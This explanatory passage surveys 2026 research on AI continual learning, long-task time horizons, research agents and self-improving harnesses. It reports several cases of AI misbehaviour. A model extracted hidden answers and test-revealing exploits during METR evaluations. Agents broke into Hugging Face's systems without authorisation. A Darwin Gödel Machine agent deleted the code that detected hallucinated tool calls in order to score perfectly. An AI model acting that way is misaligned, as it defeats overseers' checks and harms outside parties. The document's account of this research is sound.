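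This reply is strong where a job leaves a detailed written record. But an edit history that shows which shots an editor cut usually doesn't show why. A model would have to infer the reasons from many examples, much as a human apprentice does. In principle, a model could do this in context, but it would need enough examples in view at once.

Patel therefore asked whether six months of experience would require a context of 10 million or 100 million tokens, a range that includes the 25 million in the budget above. He noted that context windows had grown little since 2023 and that users found models worse at handling very long ones. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Serving a long context takes a lot of chip memory, and quality may suffer when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later handles. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good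 chance of solving it within a year or two. Anthropic sells these systems, which is a reason to treat his forecast with some caution.

Others have replied to Patel that weights may have to change, but that each copy of a model need not learn by itself. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher whom Patel quotes, expected white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if AI otherwise stopped improving, because companies could collect data on each task and train models on it. A model trained this way once can do the same job everywhere. This works for skills that many employers want, but less well for the preferences of a single employer, such as a podcast host.

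Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment below Patel's essay that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. He thought AI systems differ from people in degree, because they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn, and that both gaps are shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting tasks, and that companies had not yet made this easy to use. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle in most work, because coding agents at the time fell short of what a person could do in three hours, too short a period for months of experience to matter much.

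### Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of learning without changing the weights. A player who works out a game's rules on one level can use them on the next. Astra could choose which notes to carry forward as it played, and ARC Prize found that it developed a shorthand for them.

In one game, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another note listed the screen coordinates of the control for each operation. In a different game, the note "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction.

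With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is evidence against the view that a model with fixed weights cannot pick up an unfamiliar skill quickly. But notes alone do not explain the result, because the adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning.

The games are also unusually easy to describe, because their rules never change and a few symbols can record everything that matters, such as a position or the length of a mechanism. A podcast host's sense of what makes a good clip is much harder to write down. These results don't show whether experience in one game made Astra better at the next.

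### Experiments with a memory across tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models improve over a series of related tasks. In one of its six domains, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The designers gave the tables obscure names and stored some prices in cents and others in dollars. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

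A strong model might do well on such questions without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues compared each system with the same system starting afresh every time:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%.

The simplest method, keeping the full history in the context, did best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with it. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it rewrote at each step. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system, at $62.80 per full run. Even the best systems often kept early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong, or gave too much weight to the latest tasks.

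These results support both sides of the argument between Patel and Amodei. Models learn from experience in their context, as Amodei holds, but turning that experience into notes loses some of its value, as Patel claims. The best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

Asawa and colleagues did not change any weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared learning with and without weight changes, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They arranged 109 tasks into four series, each set in one environment: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory or a financial database. The model made 16 attempts at each task and could then learn from them before moving on. Its score counted only these attempts, made before it had learned from the task. One version kept successful attempts in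 its context. Another updated a LoRA adapter with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the second section, and a third did both.

| What changes with experience | Code (%) | Apps (%) | Laboratory (%) | Database (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
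| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Saved attempts raised the average by more than 20 points, compared with about 8 points for weight updates. A different way of updating the weights lowered the average slightly, to 27.1%. In that method, the model learned from a version of itself that had seen extra information.

The gain from doing both is less certain. The two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the 2.2-point lead over context alone could be due to chance. Adding GRPO improved the result in only 13 or 14 of 20 comparisons (four series, each in five different orders). However, under another rule that saved the best attempt from each round even if it had failed, adding GRPO raised the average by 6.3 points and improved the result in all 20 comparisons.

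Judging from the transcripts, weight updates might help by making the model check its work more often. With old attempts in its context, the model spent less time looking up documentation, but it also skipped checks that the current task required. In one task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill between a user and three roommates. One context-only attempt requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75 and submitted the work without checking. The version that also updated its weights read back its payment requests in 44% of attempts and got all 16 right, while the context-only version read them back in 6% and got 10 right. This is one selected example, but the model also checked more in the other environments when GRPO was added to saved context.

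Saved context had an advantage in this study because each series had only 21 to 44 tasks. The best context-only version stopped saving attempts once its allowance was full, and did no worse than one that replaced the oldest attempts with new ones. Saving nothing new would be a poor strategy in a job that keeps changing. In the longest series, the database tasks, weight updates alone did about as well as saved context.

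*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's prompt, learned the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. Rewriting a prompt can therefore cause forgetting too. SDFT, which updates the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, had a larger fall on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without this forgetting, but it performed badly at predicting share prices from company reports, a task with noisy feedback.

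None of the eight methods in that comparison used a search engine, the obvious way to keep up with facts that change. The results are therefore more relevant to skills and habits, which a model cannot simply look up, than to such facts.

### What would settle the question

These experiments cover dozens of tasks, but the disagreement is about months of work. Epoch AI has tested whether models improve over repeated playthroughs of a game. However, it stopped publishing charts of these experiments in September 2026.

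A decisive test would run three versions of one model in the same job for six months, each with the same budget. The first would start afresh every day, the second would have the best available notes, skills and retrieval, and the third would have all of these plus regular weight updates. Their work would be compared with that of people new to the job. Some tasks should require skills that are hard to put into words, such as editing to one person's taste, and that person should judge the results without knowing who produced them.

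*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets conditions that would make such a test realistic. The system must learn throughout, without being told when one task ends and another begins, and without anyone resetting its surroundings to erase the effects of its mistakes. Otherwise, the testers help it decide what to remember.

If the second version kept pace with the newcomers long after its history had become too long for the context window, Patel's argument would fail for that job. If it levelled off while the third kept improving, notes would be an inadequate substitute. If both levelled off well below the newcomers, the more likely problem would be the one Greenblatt identifies, that models need too many examples and judge their own work poorly.

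Even a clear result might not satisfy people who define general intelligence by the model's own abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes teaching a system new material and testing it in later sessions without external support. A system that relies on notes would fail immediately, however well it did its job, while a person without a notebook would still remember a good deal. This test fairly measures what the model has retained, but the six-month comparison would be more relevant to an employer or under OpenAI's economic definition of AGI.

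## How well do these systems handle long, open-ended work?

A system has many chances to make mistakes during a long task, and an early mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it. By late 2026, language models with tools could complete some software tasks that take a human expert about a working week. They did much worse at work that no program can grade, such as original research.

### How errors add up

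As the first section showed, a system that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, gets 100 steps right only about 37% of the time. Suppose a checker, such as a test suite, catches nine in ten of the errors, and the model repairs every error caught. The error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to about 90%. With the checker, the model could attempt 1,000 steps and have about a 37% chance of getting them all right.

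This calculation assumes that the model can fix what the checker finds. If e is the error rate per step, c the share of errors the checker catches and r the share of those that the model repairs, then

P(all n steps right) = (1 − e(1 − cr))^n

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each of 100 steps, and checks catch 90% of the errors. The chance that all the steps end up correct is 90% if the model repairs every reported error, 58% if it repairs half of them, and 37% if it repairs none. In the last case, the user at least learns that the work is faulty.

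Tools therefore help most where a program can test the result. A code interpreter reports a crash at once, and a proof assistant rejects an invalid step, but neither can detect a poor research question. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kinds of checker, so training widens the gap between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which allows no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

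### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

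P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon shrinks quickly when the user needs more reliability. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of less than 10 minutes. The slope differs between models, so these numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure them accurately.

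In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, and it had few of these left for the strongest models.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long a model can work alone. When models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a long task.

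A model's chance of success varies among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its errors were therefore far from independent, and repeated attempts would mainly help with the tasks that had mixed results.

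When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed this mainly to greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In the formula above, the first two correspond to a lower e and a higher r.

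*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

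The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned better people to the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could change too.

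A model can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another its intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand, which becomes harder as the runs get longer.

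### Clean tasks and messy work

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions and clear criteria for success, and they require no knowledge of a particular company. METR's two-hour tasks are those a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone familiar with the project might need far less time. In a follow-up study, METR found that success rates fell substantially when it assessed the whole piece of work rather than using only automatic tests.

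OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time was therefore below four hours in October, less than a tenth of the working week reported for METR's tests. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code for running models in production.

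In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data companies have published on real work to argue that METR's chart badly overstates how long a task AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He does not fault the people who made the chart, because companies had published little data on real work at the time.

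OpenAI's figures support Naam's claim about the size of the gap, but they are weaker evidence about its growth. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, OpenAI warns that researchers may have delegated a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate understates the progress. In a survey cited in the same report, OpenAI's researchers still considered themselves better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

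Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that test this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers did not consider any of the tests useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks cannot represent judgement in general, but models that finish a week of programming evidently still perform poorly on some kinds of judgement.

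### Improving a program against the clock

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 long tasks that do have a checker, such as speeding up a sorting program or improving the training of a small language model. Each task starts with code that works but performs poorly, and the model has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. The model can run a local test any number of times, but the final score comes from hidden inputs.

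AutoLab gives partial credit. On tasks about speed, the score is

½ × log(starting time ÷ model's time) ÷ log(starting time ÷ reference time)

with a maximum of 1, so a model that matches the human reference solution scores 0.5. In one two-hour task, the program initially took about 750 milliseconds and the reference solution took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 brought the time down to 18 milliseconds over 44 rounds of changes and measurements, which corresponds to a score of about 0.93. Grok 4.20 ran the test once and stopped soon afterwards.

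Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36. These scores are not shares of tasks completed. Of the 1,188 attempts by the 11 main models, 302 scored zero. Xu and colleagues read all 302 and found that many models managed their time badly. Some submitted almost immediately, and others ran out of time without submitting anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often spent most of its time on long reasoning and took fewer than ten actions.

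Xu and colleagues found that a model's persistence in testing and revising its work predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt. This is a correlation, and a stronger model may persist because it can still find changes to try. They also ran four models on 25 of the tasks in a harness that instructed them to keep optimising. Compared with the standard harness, the scores of two weaker models rose by 0.13 and 0.20, but GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.03. If GPT-5.4 had scored poorly mainly because it stopped too early, the instructions should have raised its score.

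### Scientific problems with hidden answers

In AutoLab, a model can always measure whether its last change was an improvement. Many scientific problems offer only indirect evidence, and the scientist has to decide which explanation fits it best. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both kinds of problem in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others had a hidden answer, such as which ions a solution contained, and the agent had to choose experiments to distinguish between the possibilities.

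One study tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two harnesses with the same tools, for more than 25,000 runs in all. It also estimated each model's abilities from its answers to short questions about the knowledge and reasoning that each domain required. A statistical model was then used to predict success on the full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for only 1.5%.

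The small figure for the harness applies to two very similar designs, both simple loops of model output and tool results that differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. AutoLab compared more varied harnesses, and the model Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one and 0.64 in another. A harness can evidently make a much larger difference when it changes how long a model keeps working than when it changes only the format of tool calls.

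Ríos-García and colleagues also examined the agents' reasoning. In 68% of the runs they analysed, the agent ignored a result it had obtained. In 53%, it never tested a hypothesis it had stated. It revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it in only 26% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning steps, and its labels agreed closely with human experts' labels on a sample of 25 runs.

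Ignoring evidence is probably not the main reason the agents failed. They did it most often on tasks with a known procedure (82%), where the best agents came close to full marks, and less often on tasks with a hidden answer (60%), where the best agents did much worse. An agent following a known procedure can often ignore an intermediate result without harm, but on a problem with a hidden answer, that result may be the only thing that rules out a wrong explanation.

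An experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues supports this distinction. They gave an agent the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let it continue. On a machine-learning task with a known procedure, one or two steps were enough to improve its results. On chemical identification, it improved only when it received almost the whole solution. The agents were also inconsistent. In the two chemical identification domains, the chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts at the same task was below 5%.

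These three models were well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the success rates are out of date. The failure to use evidence may have persisted, since a study of newer models found something similar.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

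Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An AI developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. One of three papers by an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, but that is weak evidence of how reliably the system can do research.

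Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional money for computing, and full web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, with almost no human help beyond one software fix. Most of the 11 colleagues who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors.

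The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses sensible and similar to their own first ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the model that did not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from this, as the agent did, that no useful signal existed.

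A second copy of the model and outside AI reviewing tools reviewed each draft. Across fifteen rounds, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not redesign the experiments. In terms of the earlier formula, c was fairly high and r was close to zero. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

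Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of resources does not explain the outcome. They also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them, and one produced a minor finding that interested the human experts.

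The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since. METR's November finding about AI-designed tests suggests that the weakness in research judgement remains, although that was a different task.

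### Paid professional work

Most professional work is harder to check than a program with tests and easier to check than an original research question. A client can usually tell whether a report is usable, but no program can fully check it. Benchmarks for such work differ in what they count as success. A model that always meets nine of a job's ten requirements scores 90% on a benchmark that gives partial credit and 0% on one that counts only fully completed jobs.

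*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. This figure counts only fully completed projects, and the systems tested are now more than a year old.

Newer results come largely from the companies that sell the models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the test gives partial credit, and the scores cover all 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable. On GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of projects in consulting, finance and design, Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor. These differences indicate progress, but they don't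 measure how many of the completed assignments a client could use without corrections.

Two other results in the same announcement come closer to measuring full completion. In a legal test from the company Harvey, a submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable. On AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore lie between 62.5% and 91% (the fifth root of 0.625), and it would reach 91% only if every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent. A user who asks each question once and cannot check the answer would be left with a wrong one at least 9% of the time.

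Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. One research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but people who needed the work done judged the results.

### Unattended use

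A mistake on a long task can also cause harm outside that task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Until developers can reliably prevent such behaviour, an unattended agent needs firm limits on its network access and permissions, and a person should approve any action that affects outside systems.

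## Can such a system build and improve its own tools?

A model with a code interpreter can write tools for its own use as well as programs for the user. A program written for one task usually helps only with that task, while a change to the harness affects every later task and a better training method affects the next model wherever it runs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model's internal abilities, the harness that developers supply, and the code an agent writes while it works.

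### Programs for the task at hand

When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 in PRO-LONG, a Duke University harness with a code sandbox, it wrote a new set of programs for each game. ARC Prize observed solvers, planners, search algorithms, models of the game's rules and programs that read the board. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote maze_solver.py for navigation, then added combat_solver.py and patrol_solver.py to handle combat and the patrols' movements. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize gives no score for these runs, so they do not show how much the programs helped.

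Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, measured this for other models. Their harness records every observation, action and result in a log file, which the model can search with code. The models often used the log to build a simulator of the game:

1. The model infers the rules from the log and writes them as a function that takes a board and an action and returns the next board.
2. It replays the recorded actions through this function and compares the predicted boards with the recorded ones.
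3. Where they differ, it corrects the rules.
4. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal in the simulator, then plays that sequence in the real game.

In m0r0, a game with two blocks in a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote such a simulator although the prompt did not ask for one. It searched through combinations of the blocks' positions and found routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without it.

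Across all 25 public games, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it had the log but could only read files. Text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and the ability to write and edit files to 41.2%. With all of these tools but no log, it scored 24.0%. GPT-5.5 therefore scored much higher with both the log and the tools than with either alone.

The programs themselves seem easy to replace. When Fox and colleagues deleted the model's files after every call, its score with the log hardly changed (40.7%). Presumably the model could rewrite a program when it needed one, or still had the code in its context window. The model did build tools, but its improvements did not accumulate across games, because each game started in an empty workspace without the solvers from earlier ones.

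### A harness that edits itself

Improvements accumulate only if the system changes something it will use again. The harness is the easiest thing to change because it is ordinary code. The usual method is to propose a change, test it, and then keep or discard it.

Before language models existed, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants.

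1. A selection program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes a basic check. The strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

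After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. The underlying model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The new features included editing part of a file instead of overwriting it, and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never made changes themselves, and the gains soon tapered off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. It made very little progress because one bad change held back every later version. The first comparison matters more here because it suggests that a better coding agent is also better at improving coding agents.

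The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's ability, so results on tests that weren't used for selection are more reliable. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on one such test, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The improved harness also raised the SWE-bench score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%, but it raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini by only 10 points.

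The system could not change its archive, its selection rule or its model. Later systems have changed parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools during a task.

Agentic Harness Engineering, a 2026 system by Lin and co-authors, adds evidence on which parts of a harness are worth changing. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system started with only a command line and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That score alone is weak evidence of improvement, because a harness of about 100 lines already gets results in the same range as far larger ones, though with different models. The ablation, which tests parts of the system separately, is more useful because it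 shows that the gain came from tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that intervenes between the model's steps). On its own, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) did not produce the gain.

### Improving a harness without an answer key

Most office work, unlike programming benchmarks, comes without tests. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to improve a harness during such work, without correct answers to compare with. The system first attempts the task with the existing harness. An editing model reads the record of that attempt and proposes two new versions, one that changes general working habits and one that adds knowledge of the field. The system runs both on the same task. The editing model then compares the runs, combines the changes that seem to have helped, and runs the combined harness.

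In one example, the model scored 43.1 with the original harness on a task that required reconciling schedule, venue, labour and budget files. It had not compared figures across files or reopened its finished documents. The score rose to 77.8 after the editor added instructions to trace each figure to its source, a procedure for reconciling the files and a script for checking the output.

On WorkBuddy-Bench, a set of coding, web and office tasks, one such round raised the average score of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 72.4 to 77.5. A larger version, with five of everything, reached 80.8, but it also chose the best of five finished outputs, which may account for part of the extra gain.

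The table shows what happened when Xu and colleagues removed parts of the one-round version. The library stores harnesses and lessons from earlier tasks.

| Version | WorkBuddy-Bench | JobBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 72.4 | 31.5 |
| Full method, one round | 77.5 | 36.0 |
| Without the library | 74.4 | 34.2 |
| With two general-purpose editors | 74.6 | 32.3 |
| Without combining the changes | 75.9 | 34.1 |

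Each part seems to help, but the full method's scores varied by about 2 points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Removing the tests lowered scores more. When the editor changed the harness without first running anything or consulting the library, the score on coding tasks fell from 73.4 to 63.2. A library from earlier one-round experiments brought the scores back to about their original level, and a library from the larger version raised them by 0.9 to 5.1 points, depending on the type of task. The system had therefore learned something from its tests about how to improve harnesses.

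The editor behind the 80.8 result was Claude Opus 4.8, a different model from the one doing the tasks, so the result is not strictly self-improvement. Xu and colleagues also had five models each act as their own editor, with a smaller budget, and all five improved on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5, for example, gained 3.0 to 5.5 points.

### Improving the next model's training

None of these systems changes the model's weights. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, affects the next model indirectly by improving the software that trains it. Engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator that runs and scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini models with some of the best earlier versions, and the models propose edits. The evaluator scores the edited programs, and AlphaEvolve saves the promising ones in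 a database for use in later prompts.

Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made one important kernel (a low-level program for the chip) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

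Saving 1% of training time is valuable to a company that spends so much on training, but such gains can be limited. If making the kernel 1.23 times as fast saved 1% of the training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version could not save more than about 5%. A faster kernel also makes the next model cheaper to train, but it makes the model more capable only if the company spends the saving on further training.

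### Shrinking and growing gains

Whether self-improvement leads far depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round gains half as much as the last. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20 but never exceeds it. In general, if each gain is r times the previous one and r is less than 1,

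total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, the limit is 100 points. With r = 1, every round adds 10 points and there is no limit. With r = 1.1, the gains grow, and ten rounds add about 159 points, compared with just under 20 when r = 0.5.

The Harness² results look more like the shrinking case. One round used four runs of each task and gained 5.1 points on WorkBuddy-Bench. The larger version used 20 runs of each task and gained only 3.3 points more. If each set of four runs gained a fixed fraction of what the previous set gained, that fraction would be about 0.4 and the total gain would level off near 8.5 points, barely above the 8.4 already reached. But two measurements cannot establish the shape of a curve, and the larger version tried more alternatives side by side instead of building each improvement on the last. Xu and colleagues also tested up to five successive rounds on coding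 and office tasks. Scores rose with every round but ended below those of the side-by-side version.

The Darwin Gödel Machine built on its own improvements and was still finding better agents after round 56 of 80. One run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have kept improving. Benchmark scores capped at 100% must eventually flatten even if the underlying ability keeps growing, so they can understate how well a self-improvement loop works.

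### Raising the score without doing the task better

A loop of this kind keeps whatever the evaluator scores highly, including changes that exploit a fault in the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues found a clear example when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a form of hallucination. After very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed.

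To detect hallucinated tool calls, Zhang and colleagues had the harness add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting false tool results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after two rounds of changes because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model was still hallucinating tool calls, but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

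The agents could not see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of gaming happened more often when agents could see it. Hiding the evaluator therefore helps but is not enough if the system can still alter the evidence the evaluator relies on. Here a person found the problem by reading the change, which is feasible for two small edits but much harder for thousands.

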